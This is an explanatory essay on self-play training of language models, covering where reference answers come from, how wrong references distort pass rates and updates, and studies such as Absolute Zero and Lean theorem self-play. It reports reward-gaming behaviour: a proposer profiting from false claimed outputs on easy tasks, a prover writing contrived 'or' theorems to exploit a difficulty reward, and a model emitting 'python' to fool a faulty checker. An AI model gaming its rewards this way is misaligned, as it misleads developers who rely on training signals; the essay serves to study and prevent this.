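# Can a model's own claimed output serve as the reference answer for tasks it wrote?

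## How a model is scored on tasks it wrote itself

Self-play is a family of methods for training language models in which a model writes its own practice tasks, attempts them and learns from the results. The term is also used for game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which improved by playing against themselves. The rules of a game determine who won, but a question the model made up has no such rules, so scoring an attempt requires a reference answer. That answer might come from another computer program, a document or the model itself.

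The model's own claimed output is the easiest reference answer to obtain, but a model that misunderstands a question may record a wrong answer as the right one and then earn a reward for repeating it. How much harm this does depends on how the training loop uses the answer, which is easiest to see by following one task through the loop.

### One task, start to finish

A language model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces an answer, a rule assigns that answer a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-reward answers more likely. This process doesn't require anyone to write out the reasoning that leads to a good answer.

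Here is an invented example of a kind of task that several self-play systems use. The question is what this Python code prints.

```
def f(xs, n):
    return sum(1 for x in xs if x <= n)

print(f([3, 7, 9, 7], 7))
```

The function counts the numbers in a list that are less than or equal to a limit. When the limit is 7, it counts the 3 and both 7s, so the code prints 3.

The model that writes the tasks is the *proposer*, and the model that answers them is the *solver*. Often these are the same weights under two different prompts, as in the experiments in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026). The steps below roughly follow that paper's description of the loop.

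1. The proposer writes the function and the call. It may also state what the code will print. That statement, as long as nobody has checked it, is the *claimed output*. Suppose the proposer misses the equals sign in `<=`, counts only the 3, and claims 1.
2. The training program fixes a *reference*, the answer it will compare every attempt with. (Researchers also call this the gold answer, the label or the answer key.) If a Python interpreter runs the code, the reference is 3. If the training program takes the proposer at its word, the reference is 1.
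3. The solver receives the code without the reference and answers several times, say eight. The answers can differ because a language model picks each next piece of text partly by chance.
4. The training program compares each answer with the reference.
5. It assigns rewards: to the solver for answers that match, and to the proposer for a task of useful difficulty.
6. It updates the weights, and the altered model writes the next batch of tasks.

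An interpreter used this way is an *executor*, a program outside the model that computes the output of code. For now, the executor supplies the reference answer. Suppose five of the eight attempts give 3 and the other three give 1.

### Two rewards from one reference

The solver gets a reward of 1 for each of the five attempts that match the reference and 0 for each of the other three.

The proposer needs its own reward because otherwise it could keep writing trivial tasks such as `print(1 + 1)`. The solver has nothing left to learn from a task it always gets right, and a task it never gets right gives it no success to build on. The training program therefore measures a task's difficulty by its *pass rate*, the share of solver attempts that match the reference, here 5/8. It uses the same reference to mark the solver's answers and to measure how hard the proposer's task was.

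Systems turn the pass rate into a reward in different ways. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), where an executor computes the reference, gives the proposer nothing if the pass rate is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 minus the pass rate. The counting task would earn 3/8. The paper's stated aim is moderate difficulty, but by this formula a task that the solver gets right once in eight tries earns 7/8, more than one it gets right half the time. For arithmetic and algebra, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives a flat reward of 1 for any task on which the attempts neither all agree nor all differ. Pu and colleagues use 1 minus the pass rate even when the pass rate is 0, so a task that the solver fails on every attempt earns the full reward. It then matters a good deal whether the attempts failed because the task was hard or because the reference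 was wrong.

The solver's and proposer's rewards can use different references. In one configuration that Pu and colleagues ran, the executor's output determines the solver's reward, while the proposer's claimed output determines how difficult the task counts as. This *claim-based difficulty* is the share of solver attempts that do not match the claimed output (5/8 for the counting task, compared with 3/8 when the executor's output is the reference). A bad reference in the solver's reward directly pushes the model toward wrong answers, while one in the proposer's reward changes which tasks the model writes.

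### Which tasks get used

A *pass band* is the range of pass rates, excluding 0% and 100%, within which a task is used for training. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, keep tasks that the solver gets right one to seven times out of eight. The counting task is kept because the solver got it right five times. It would have been dropped if all eight attempts had answered 3, or if all eight had answered 1.

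R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, uses a narrower band, keeping a task only if the task's pass rate falls in a range that the designers set by hand. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) points out that this requires a round of solver attempts on every candidate task, including the ones R-Zero then discards.

A pass band is one example of a *gate*, any filter that decides which proposed tasks enter training. Pu and colleagues use another common gate, which is unrelated to difficulty. They run each proposed program twice and admit the task only if the program finishes and gives the same output both times. Without such a check, a program that prints a random number could enter training with a reference answer that can't be worked out by reasoning.

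Eight attempts are also a small sample. A solver with a 5% chance of getting a task right on each attempt will fail all eight about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). A pass rate of 0 of 8 may therefore mean that the task is hard but solvable, that it has no answer, or that the reference is wrong.

### How the marks change the model

Most of these loops use a general method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model (a separate network that scores answers) and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for any other. "Verifiable" means that an answer can be compared with a reference or a rule. The term doesn't specify where the reference comes from, so a loop can run the same comparison code on a reference that the model made up.

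*Group-relative updates* turn such rewards into changes to the weights. For each task, the training program subtracts the average reward of all the attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread. The update makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

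For the counting task, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct attempt scores about +0.77 and each of the three wrong ones about −1.29, so a wrong attempt counts for more in the update than a correct one, though the positive and negative scores balance in total. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the standard method of this type. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update from one task is the group's standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between its right and wrong attempts. With k correct attempts out of 8, the standard deviation is the square root of k(8 − k), divided by 8, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success, and 0 for a unanimous group. Because unanimous groups produce no update, *DAPO* (2025) discards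 them and keeps sampling until the batch is full of tasks on which the attempts disagree.

This is the technical reason for the pass band. However, the training program only measures whether attempts match the reference and has no separate way to check whether the reference is correct. If the reference for the counting task were 1, three of the eight attempts would match it, so the group would still be mixed and the update would be just as large, but in the opposite direction.

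*Fine-tuning on selected samples*, also called expert iteration or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is the simpler alternative. The training program keeps only the attempts whose final answer matches the reference and trains the model to reproduce them.

Chauhan and colleagues use this method, keeping at most two distinct matching solutions per task. Wrong attempts never reach the training set, so the model isn't trained against them. Selection depends only on the final answer, so an attempt with faulty reasoning can get in if its answer happens to match the reference. A solver that forgot the second 7 and then miscounted the list by one would still arrive at 3, and the model would learn from that attempt as readily as from a correct count.

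### Where the reference can come from

In another setup, an executor computes the reference answer, but the answer can still be wrong because the solver sees something different from what the executor runs. Suppose the proposer writes a sentence, "Count the numbers in the list that are at most 7", and then a program to carry it out. The solver sees the sentence and the list but not the program. If the proposer mistakenly used `<` instead of `<=`, the interpreter will run the program as written and return 1, leaving out any 7s in the list.

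| Source of the reference | In the counting task | Who could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Executor, running the code that the solver sees | The interpreter prints 3 | Hardly anyone, provided the code prints the same thing on every run |
| Claimed output | The proposer writes 1 | The proposer, and probably the solver too if they share weights |
| Executor, running a program that the model wrote from its own specification | The sentence has "at most 7", the program has `<`, the interpreter prints 1 | The proposer, in turning the sentence into code |
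| Majority vote among the solver's answers | Five of eight attempts give 3, so the reference is 3 | The solver, whenever most attempts make the same mistake |
| Document or known answer | A worksheet gives the count as 3, and the proposer writes a question around it | The worksheet's author, or the proposer if the question does not fit the answer |
| Second model | Another model works from the same sentence and supplies 3 | The second model, possibly with the same misreading as the first |

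Real systems exist for all of these, and for mixtures of them. For example, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a system called SPICE that retrieves passages from a large collection of documents and builds tasks whose answers rest on those passages. In one mixed case, Chen and colleagues have the proposer of a programming problem write five unit tests, small checks that a program must pass, and reward the solver by the fraction of tests its program passes. An interpreter can run the tests, but the proposer chose the expected results, so they are closer to claims than to outputs an executor computed.

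An *executor reward* is a reward for matching the executor's output, which many papers label "grounded". An *agreement reward* is a reward for matching the model's other answers to the same task, usually labeled "self-consistency" or "intrinsic". Pu and colleagues make the agreement reward proportional to the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so each of the five attempts that answered 3 would get 5/8 and each of the three that answered 1 would get 3/8. The voting scheme of Chen and colleagues gives 1 to each attempt in the majority and 0 to the rest. A *pseudo-label* is a reference that the model itself produced, by a vote or otherwise. A *correlated error* is the same mistake in both the reference and the attempt, which comparing the two cannot detect.

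The main argument against using the claimed output as the reference answer is correlated error. Chen and colleagues argue that there is no inherent reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's, since both usually start from the same pretrained model. On this view, the claimed output is roughly one more attempt at the task, but training treats it as correct from the start. It may deserve more trust when the proposer has an advantage the solver lacks, for example because it started from a known answer and wrote the question afterwards. But in the counting task, the proposer had no such advantage and made a mistake reading the same line of code the solver was given.

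Letting the model supply the reference answers is attractive because people no longer have to. Zhao and colleagues argue that expert labelling does not scale well, and that the developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to copy answers from. A loop that writes both its questions and its answers avoids those limits and can run for as long as someone pays for the computing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the possible checking signals by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top, then code execution, then learned judges, and a model's confidence or agreement with itself at the bottom. It also warns that signals at the bottom risk a self-confirming loop, in which the generator and the evaluator share weights and therefore biases. For example, a human-written key with the answer 3 will mark a model wrong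 every time it answers 1, but a key written by the model may never do so.

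## How a wrong reference changes measured difficulty and accuracy

A wrong reference can give an easy task a low pass rate, or give a high pass rate to a task that the solver almost always gets wrong. Which of these happens depends on how often the solver repeats the proposer's mistake.

### The pass rate against an unreliable claim

The derivation below does not come from a published paper, though it needs only elementary probability. Suppose the proposer states an answer to a task and the solver attempts the same task, each drawing its answer independently of the other. Three numbers describe the situation:

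- *p* is the solver's true accuracy, the chance that an attempt is right.
- *c* is the chance that the claimed output is right.
- *q* is the chance that an attempt matches the claim when the claim is wrong.

With probability c the claim is right, and an attempt then matches it with probability p. With probability 1 − c the claim is wrong, and an attempt matches it with probability q. The measured pass rate m is therefore

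m = cp + (1 − c)q

and subtracting p gives the size of the distortion:

m − p = (1 − c)(q − p)

The first factor is how often the claim is wrong, and the second determines the direction of the error. The measured pass rate is too low if the solver is more likely to find the right answer than to repeat the proposer's mistake, and too high if it is less likely. When q equals p, the errors cancel and m is correct no matter how many claims are wrong, so an accurate pass rate doesn't show that the references are accurate.

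Suppose a solver gets a task right 80% of the time and a proposer's claims are right 60% of the time. Their mistakes are scattered, so when a claim is wrong, an attempt matches it only 2% of the time. The solver's measured accuracy is then m = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.488. The solver is recorded as failing about half the time, which is indistinguishable from its result on a harder task with perfect references.

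Suppose both roles misread the question in the same way, for instance by taking `<=` for `<`. The solver and the claim are each right 10% of the time, and an attempt matches a wrong claim 85% of the time. The pass rate is then m = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.775. A developer would expect a pass rate like this from a model that had learned the material, but the solver is wrong 90% of the time.

A wrong claimed output can raise the pass rate only on tasks that the solver gets wrong more than half the time. The pass rate rises only when q is larger than p, and q can't exceed 1 − p because any attempt that matches a wrong claim must itself be wrong, so p has to be below one half. The pass rate can fall on any task the solver sometimes gets right.

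If the proposer and solver share weights, and stating an answer amounts to making one more attempt, then c equals p and m is the chance that two attempts agree. Suppose a solver gives the right answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 10%. Two of its attempts agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The value of m is also 0.82 for a solver that gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 90%.

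So a lot depends on q, which one published figure suggests can be small. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic marking, describes a case in which the references came from a majority vote. Only 37% of the references were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as the true answer would have produced. This is possible because a wrong attempt still gets the 0 it should get unless it matches the wrong reference. A wrong reference produces a wrong reward only when the attempt is right or repeats the same error, which has probability p + q. The survey's two figures imply that p + q is about 13% for the tasks with wrong references.

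A pass band lowers the share of wrong references when mistakes are scattered, but not when they are shared. Suppose the band keeps only tasks where one to seven of the solver's eight attempts match the reference. Over many tasks like the first example, a wrong claim matches none of the eight attempts 85% of the time, so the band drops those tasks. This cuts the share of wrong references from 40% to about 11%. Over many tasks like the second example, the band keeps 73% of the wrong claims and only 57% of the right ones, because the solver often fails all eight attempts when the reference is correct. The share of wrong references therefore rises slightly, from 90% to 92%.

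### What the proposer earns from a false claim

So far the errors have been accidents. The proposer's reward can make them profitable.

Suppose the reward is 1 minus the pass rate, and the solver gives the right answer with probability p and the proposer's false answer with probability q. A true claim then earns 1 − p on average and a false one earns 1 − q, so the false claim earns more whenever p > q. The difference, p − q, is largest on the tasks the solver finds easiest. For example, a solver will always get `print(1 + 1)` right, so claiming the output is 3 earns the proposer the maximum reward of 1, while claiming 2 earns 0. The claim-based variant that Pu and colleagues ran has this form of reward.

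This can happen without the model planning to deceive. Any language model sometimes states a wrong answer by mistake. Wrong answers to easy tasks earn high rewards, and the update makes the text that preceded a high reward more likely. If nothing else keeps the claimed answers correct, c would probably fall during training. The tasks would then appear in the logs to be getting harder, when the proposer was actually writing easy tasks and getting more of the answers wrong.

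A designer could reduce this incentive by applying Absolute Zero's reward rule to claimed outputs. The rule gives no reward at pass rates of 0 and 1, and Zhao and colleagues use it with references that Python computes. Under this rule, the false claim about `print(1 + 1)` would receive a reward of 0. More generally, if each of eight attempts matches the claim with probability x, the average reward is (1 − x) − (1 − x)⁸. The second term removes the reward of 1 that the task would otherwise receive when no attempt matches.

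In the first example above, the rule reverses the incentive. A true claim (x = 0.8) earns 0.20 on average and a false one (x = 0.02) earns 0.13. Without the rule, the false claim would have earned 0.98. However, the average reward peaks at about 0.65, when x ≈ 0.26, and the proposer can reach that peak with a true or a false claim. It can write a task that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, or it can take an easier task and claim a wrong answer that the solver gives about a quarter of the time. A claim matched by exactly one of the eight attempts earns 0.875 whether or not it is true.

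In the counting task from the previous section, five attempts gave the right answer, 3, and three gave the wrong answer, 1. Absolute Zero's rule therefore doesn't affect the reward for either claim, and the proposer earns 0.375 for the true claim and 0.625 for the false one.

### Evidence that training tolerates errors

Even human-written reference answers contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems. Several experiments suggest that a model can still learn from marks that are wrong much more often than that.

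The theory behind this reply uses *Youden's index*, or J, which is a checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If a checker rewards 90 of 100 right attempts and 20 of 100 wrong ones, those rates are 0.9 and 0.2, so J is 0.7. A perfect checker has a J of 1, one that rewards attempts at random has a J of 0, and one that rewards wrong attempts more often than right ones has a negative J.

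Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how group-relative updates move probability between the right and wrong answers to a single task. The total probability of the wrong answers shrinks when J is above 0, stays constant when J is 0 and grows when J is negative. As long as J is above 0, then, errors should slow learning but not change its outcome. At a J of 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would with a perfect checker.

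To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They randomly changed the test verdicts, independently for each attempt, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Right attempts rewarded | Wrong attempts rewarded | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
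| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The threshold is clear. The two rows with a J of 0.3 also suggest that rewarding wrong attempts does more damage than failing to reward right ones. But the claim about the final outcome remains theoretical, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data and the noisy ones had not caught up by then. The claim also assumes training without the KL penalty, a common term in the training objective that keeps the model near its starting point. With that penalty, which Pu and colleagues' self-play runs include, the theory predicts that final accuracy depends on J.

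Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how errors are distributed within a group of attempts. They trained two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and validated on another 90. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for a whole group of attempts with a fixed probability, and redrew the inversions each time a problem came up. Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 without inversions. Its average stayed within 1 point of that at the tested error rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, which is wider than the measured loss. Pu and colleagues cite the result as tolerance of up to 15% label noise.

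Errors that invert all the marks in a group do little harm because they reverse the update from that group, and the correct updates outweigh the reversed ones. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update keeps 60% of its strength, although clipping and a penalty for badly formatted answers in the training method complicate this. Errors that affect individual attempts instead scramble the comparisons within a group. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's best scores were about 0.86 with individual errors and 0.89 with whole-group errors, though most of these score comparisons rest on one or two runs.

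Other experiments partly agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that with up to 30% of the labels corrupted, test performance stayed close to that of clean training in most settings, and that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests with natural gaps instead of artificial noise, and found that the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow during training. But nearly half of the reward that leaked through those gaps went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks, which the overall averages did not show.

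### Whether the tolerance extends to claimed outputs

Rad and Plesner studied *random* errors, where the chance of a wrong mark depends only on whether the attempt is right. With *systematic* errors, the chance also depends on something else, such as the wording of the answer or a particular misreading of the question. Random and systematic errors can have very different effects even when they occur at the same rate.

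*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) demonstrates this with simple arithmetic tasks and deliberately faulty checkers. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", because the model learned to produce the word. When a faulty rule of this kind applied only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The paper concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts the course of training well, because neither describes the pattern of errors.

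A wrong claimed output is a systematic error because it rewards the same wrong answer whenever it appears. If no attempt gives that answer, the model learns nothing from the task. If one attempt gives it, that attempt scores about +2.65 after the group-relative calculation, and every other attempt, including any correct ones, scores about −0.38.

A model's own mistakes make particularly bad references. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with its own wrong answers as the references. An earlier experiment had done this and reported little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong references were correct. They removed these, which left 12,769 problems. Training on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct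 references, and no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. With 10% wrong references, the loss was 1.5 points.

This did not show in the training logs. Zhu and Kang report an average reward 149% higher on the noisy data, and describe a confirmation loop in which the model is rewarded for errors it was already inclined to make. The same effect produced the pass rate of 0.775 in the second numerical example. However, scattered errors were no safer when every reference was wrong. With random integers as the references, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started.

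Some of the apparent tolerance of wrong references may also come from the models tested, which may improve without learning from the correct references. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one of the survey's cases, entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. In another, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

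The earlier identity also gives J for claimed outputs. A right attempt earns a reward only if the claim is right, so the true-positive rate is c. A wrong attempt earns one only if the claim is wrong in the same way, so the false-positive rate is (1 − c)q/(1 − p). J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the first example it is 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts slower learning in the right direction. In the second it is 0.1 − 0.85 = −0.75, well within the range where the theory predicts collapse. Because q can't exceed 1 − p, J is always above 0 when claims are right more than half the time.

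That last result favors claimed outputs, but it assumes the proposer answers the task anew each time it comes up. A self-play loop normally fixes the reference once. J for that task is then 1 if the recorded claim is right, but if the claim is wrong, no right attempt can earn a reward and J is 0 or less, no matter how often the model returns to the task. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors at every encounter and state that their results do not establish robustness to persistent biases.

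Errors can still average out across similar tasks, so how often a reference is wrong matters less than whether the same kind of question goes wrong each time. If a proposer misreads `<=` one time in five, it will write four correct references for every wrong one, and the correct ones should outweigh the wrong ones, much as they do under random noise. If it misreads `<=` every time, the solver will learn the same mistake from every task that contains the symbol.

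The other difference is that Rad, Plesner, and Zhu and Kang all used fixed sets of tasks. Gupta and Joshi class Zhu and Kang's wrong references as errors that a model cannot exploit, which lower accuracy gradually instead of causing a sudden collapse. The model can't exploit them because they are tied to particular questions and it doesn't choose the questions. In self-play, the model writes the questions. If a false claim earns the proposer more reward than a true one, training can steer it toward questions it answers wrongly, and an error rate that was harmless at the start may rise. Rad and colleagues left the case where the model and the error rates change together to future work. Pu and colleagues saw self-play collapse while J was still above 0, but their J describes how well the gate filters tasks, not how accurately the solver is marked.

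The tolerance results also apply only to the solver's reward. If an executor marks the solver's attempts and the loop uses the claimed output only to measure difficulty, the solver's marks have a J of 1, but the proposer can still earn the maximum reward by claiming that `print(1 + 1)` prints 3.

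## Absolute Zero, where an executor computes the reference

In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2025, the proposer writes a program and an input but doesn't state the output, so it can't benefit from claiming a false one. Python runs the program, and the result becomes the reference for both marking the solver and measuring difficulty. The system is therefore useful for identifying self-play problems that aren't caused by wrong references.

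### How a proposal becomes a task

Training starts from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. The model writes a first stock of programs from it. After that, the proposer sees up to six earlier tasks each time, with an instruction to write something different. The training program then checks each proposal:

- It runs the program on the proposed input and rejects the proposal if Python raises an error or the program returns nothing.
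- It rejects programs that use certain modules (libraries of ready-made code). Some, such as `subprocess`, could damage the machine that runs the code. Others, such as `random` and `time`, could make the output change from one run to the next.
- It calls the function a second time on the same input and rejects the proposal if the two outputs differ.

Zhao and colleagues call each program only twice to save computing, but two calls can't prove that a program always gives the same output. The published check also makes both calls within one Python process, so it can miss programs whose output changes only when Python restarts. For example, a program that returns `hash("abc")` would pass, because by default Python picks a new random seed for text hashes each time it starts and keeps it until it stops. The reference would then be a number that a later run couldn't reproduce. This does little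 harm, since the solver has almost no chance of guessing the number, and a task with a pass rate of 0 gives the proposer no reward.

### The three task types

Every task is built from a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever one is missing.

| Task type | What the proposer writes | What the solver sees | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction (predict the output) | A program and an input | The program and the input | It compares the solver's output with the computed one |
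| Abduction (find an input) | A program and an input | The program and the output | It runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs |
| Induction (write the program) | New inputs for an existing program, and a short message about it | The message and half of the input-output pairs | It runs the solver's program on all the inputs, including the hidden half |

In deduction, Python compares values instead of text, so `{1, 2}` and `{2, 1}` count as the same answer.

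Abduction needs a different check because several inputs can give the same output. The counting function from the first section returns 3 for the list `[3, 7, 9, 7]` with a limit of 7, and also for `[1, 2, 3]` with a limit of 5. A solver given only the program and the 3 can't determine which input the proposer used. If the training program used the proposer's input as the reference and required solvers to match it, it would mark nearly every correct answer wrong, and an easy task would appear almost impossible.

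Running the program on the solver's input avoids this. In one published example, the solver had to find a list and a target for which a search function returns 1. It tried several inputs by hand and chose one that the proposer hadn't used, and the function returned 1 when Python ran it. A proposer could make abduction trivial by writing a program that returns 3 whatever the input, but then every attempt would succeed and the proposer would get no reward.

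In induction, the hidden pairs catch a solver that only memorizes the examples it saw. The proposer includes a message because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. The message is the only thing the proposer writes that nobody checks. A misleading message can make the task harder, but it can't change the outputs Python uses to mark the solver's program.

### The rewards

The solver earns 1 for an answer that matches the reference. The proposer earns 1 − r̄, where r̄ is the pass rate over eight attempts, or 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1. Zhao and colleagues combine these rewards with penalties of −0.5 for a well-formatted but wrong response and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that fails validation counts as badly formatted, so the proposer gets −1 for a program that crashes. The combined reward therefore favors programs that are difficult and also run.

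Unlike GRPO, the training program compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type across the whole batch, which gives six averages (two roles times three task types). A task that the solver always gets right can therefore still change the weights, whereas under GRPO it would have no effect.

### Results from 2025

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives accuracy before and after self-play, and the overall figure is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

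| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The 7B coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model at the time, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. On Llama, training on human-curated mathematics problems did slightly better than self-play (20.5 versus 19.2 overall).

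The mathematics gains are striking because every training task was a Python task, but the models may not have learned new mathematics. The official instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.0 on the same tests, close to what self-play achieved, so the starting models may have needed little further training to reach that level.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examined this in the 3B and 7B coder models by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The self-play models did better than the starting models when k was small, but worse when k was large. This suggests that training made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The deficit at large k wasn't statistically significant, so the results are better evidence that self-play failed to expand the range of problems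 the models could solve than that it narrowed that range.

Chae and colleagues also argue theoretically that self-play can't find solutions to which the starting model assigns zero probability. I don't think this rules out much in practice, since a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

Chae and colleagues took 800 output-prediction questions from different stages of training to see whether the tasks became harder, and found that later ones had lower pass rates. If the references had been the model's own claimed outputs, pass rates could have fallen because more of the references were wrong. Python computed the references here, so the later questions were harder for the model.

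Harder questions may not have contributed much, though. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score for Qwen2.5-7B fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. *CompassPlay* (2026), which tests a different proposer reward, includes a similar comparison on the 7B coder model. Training both roles gave 56.9% on coding and 47.7% on mathematics, averaged over three runs. A single run that trained only the solver gave 55.0% and 48.0%. Chae and colleagues replaced the proposer's reward with 1 − 2|r̄ − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and final validation accuracy dropped by 2%.

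### Valid proofs of contrived theorems

Even when a correct reference lets us check the answers to a question, the question may not have been worth asking. The clearest evidence for this comes from formal mathematics, where the check is even stricter than running Python. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. The compiler checks each attempt directly, so the training program needs no stored answer.

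*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialized in proofs, on 3,323 target theorems. For each target that the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a related, simpler theorem for practice. The solver attempted every theorem eight times. The proposer's difficulty reward was 0 for practice theorems that the solver never proved and for the easiest 30% of the batch, and 1 minus the pass rate for the rest.

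With this reward alone, the proposer's theorems deteriorated. After about 4 million generations, it began to write long conclusions that joined many alternatives with "or". Eventually, over 80% of its theorems had an "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as a target's. This form probably suited the reward because a proof of "A or B or C" needs to establish only one of them, so a long list of alternatives can be provable and still confusing enough that the solver often fails.

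The solver ended up with more provable practice theorems than before, and every proof it learned from was valid, but the extra practice didn't help it prove more of the targets.

Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a third role, the Guide, which scores each practice theorem on how relevant it is to the target and how cleanly it is stated. They multiply the difficulty reward by this score. Apart from some initial training to answer in the right format, the Guide is a copy of the starting model that stays fixed during self-play. Its judgments still depend partly on people, because the researchers read the proposer's theorems during a long trial run and wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark down the flaws they found.

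With the Guide, the practice theorems stayed close to the targets in length and form. To compare the variants, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far and estimated where it would level off. The estimate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point difference is only just large enough to take seriously, but the version with the Guide was also ahead throughout training.

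Two other variants help explain the result. A proposer that never trained did worse than the one that deteriorated, because the solver soon mastered everything the proposer wrote. A proposer that trained on difficulty alone and never saw the targets produced plenty of hard theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning and no practice theorems. Showing the proposer the targets seems to have mattered more than the Guide did.

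The full system eventually solved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did in four attempts at each. That comparison favors the small model, which had trained for many rounds on those theorems.

The Guide starts from the same weights as the proposer, so the model is judging its own work. But the Guide's mistakes only affect which theorems the proposer learns to write. A bad score can't make Lean accept a false proof, so the solver's rewards stay correct.

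Correct checking also doesn't guarantee a useful range of pass rates. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a group-relative method called CISPO, its answers to each theorem became nearly identical. Most pass rates moved to 0 or 1, which left the proposer almost no reward to learn from. Chae and colleagues saw the same loss of variety in Absolute Zero, where it happened more slowly when the proposer didn't train.

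### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

A difficulty reward gives two tasks with the same pass rate the same score, even though the solver may learn very different things from them. *CompassPlay* replaces this reward with an estimate of how much training on a task would help the solver with a chosen set of reference problems.

The estimate uses gradients, which describe how a model's error on a task changes as each weight changes. Let g be the gradient for the proposed task and g_ref the gradient for the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the error on the reference problems by approximately η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product. That number also grows when g is simply large, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

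reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The score is 1 if the proposed task pushes the weights in the same direction as the reference problems, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The method still depends on correct answers because it computes g from a verified solution. If it used a false claimed output instead, it would measure the value of learning the false answer.

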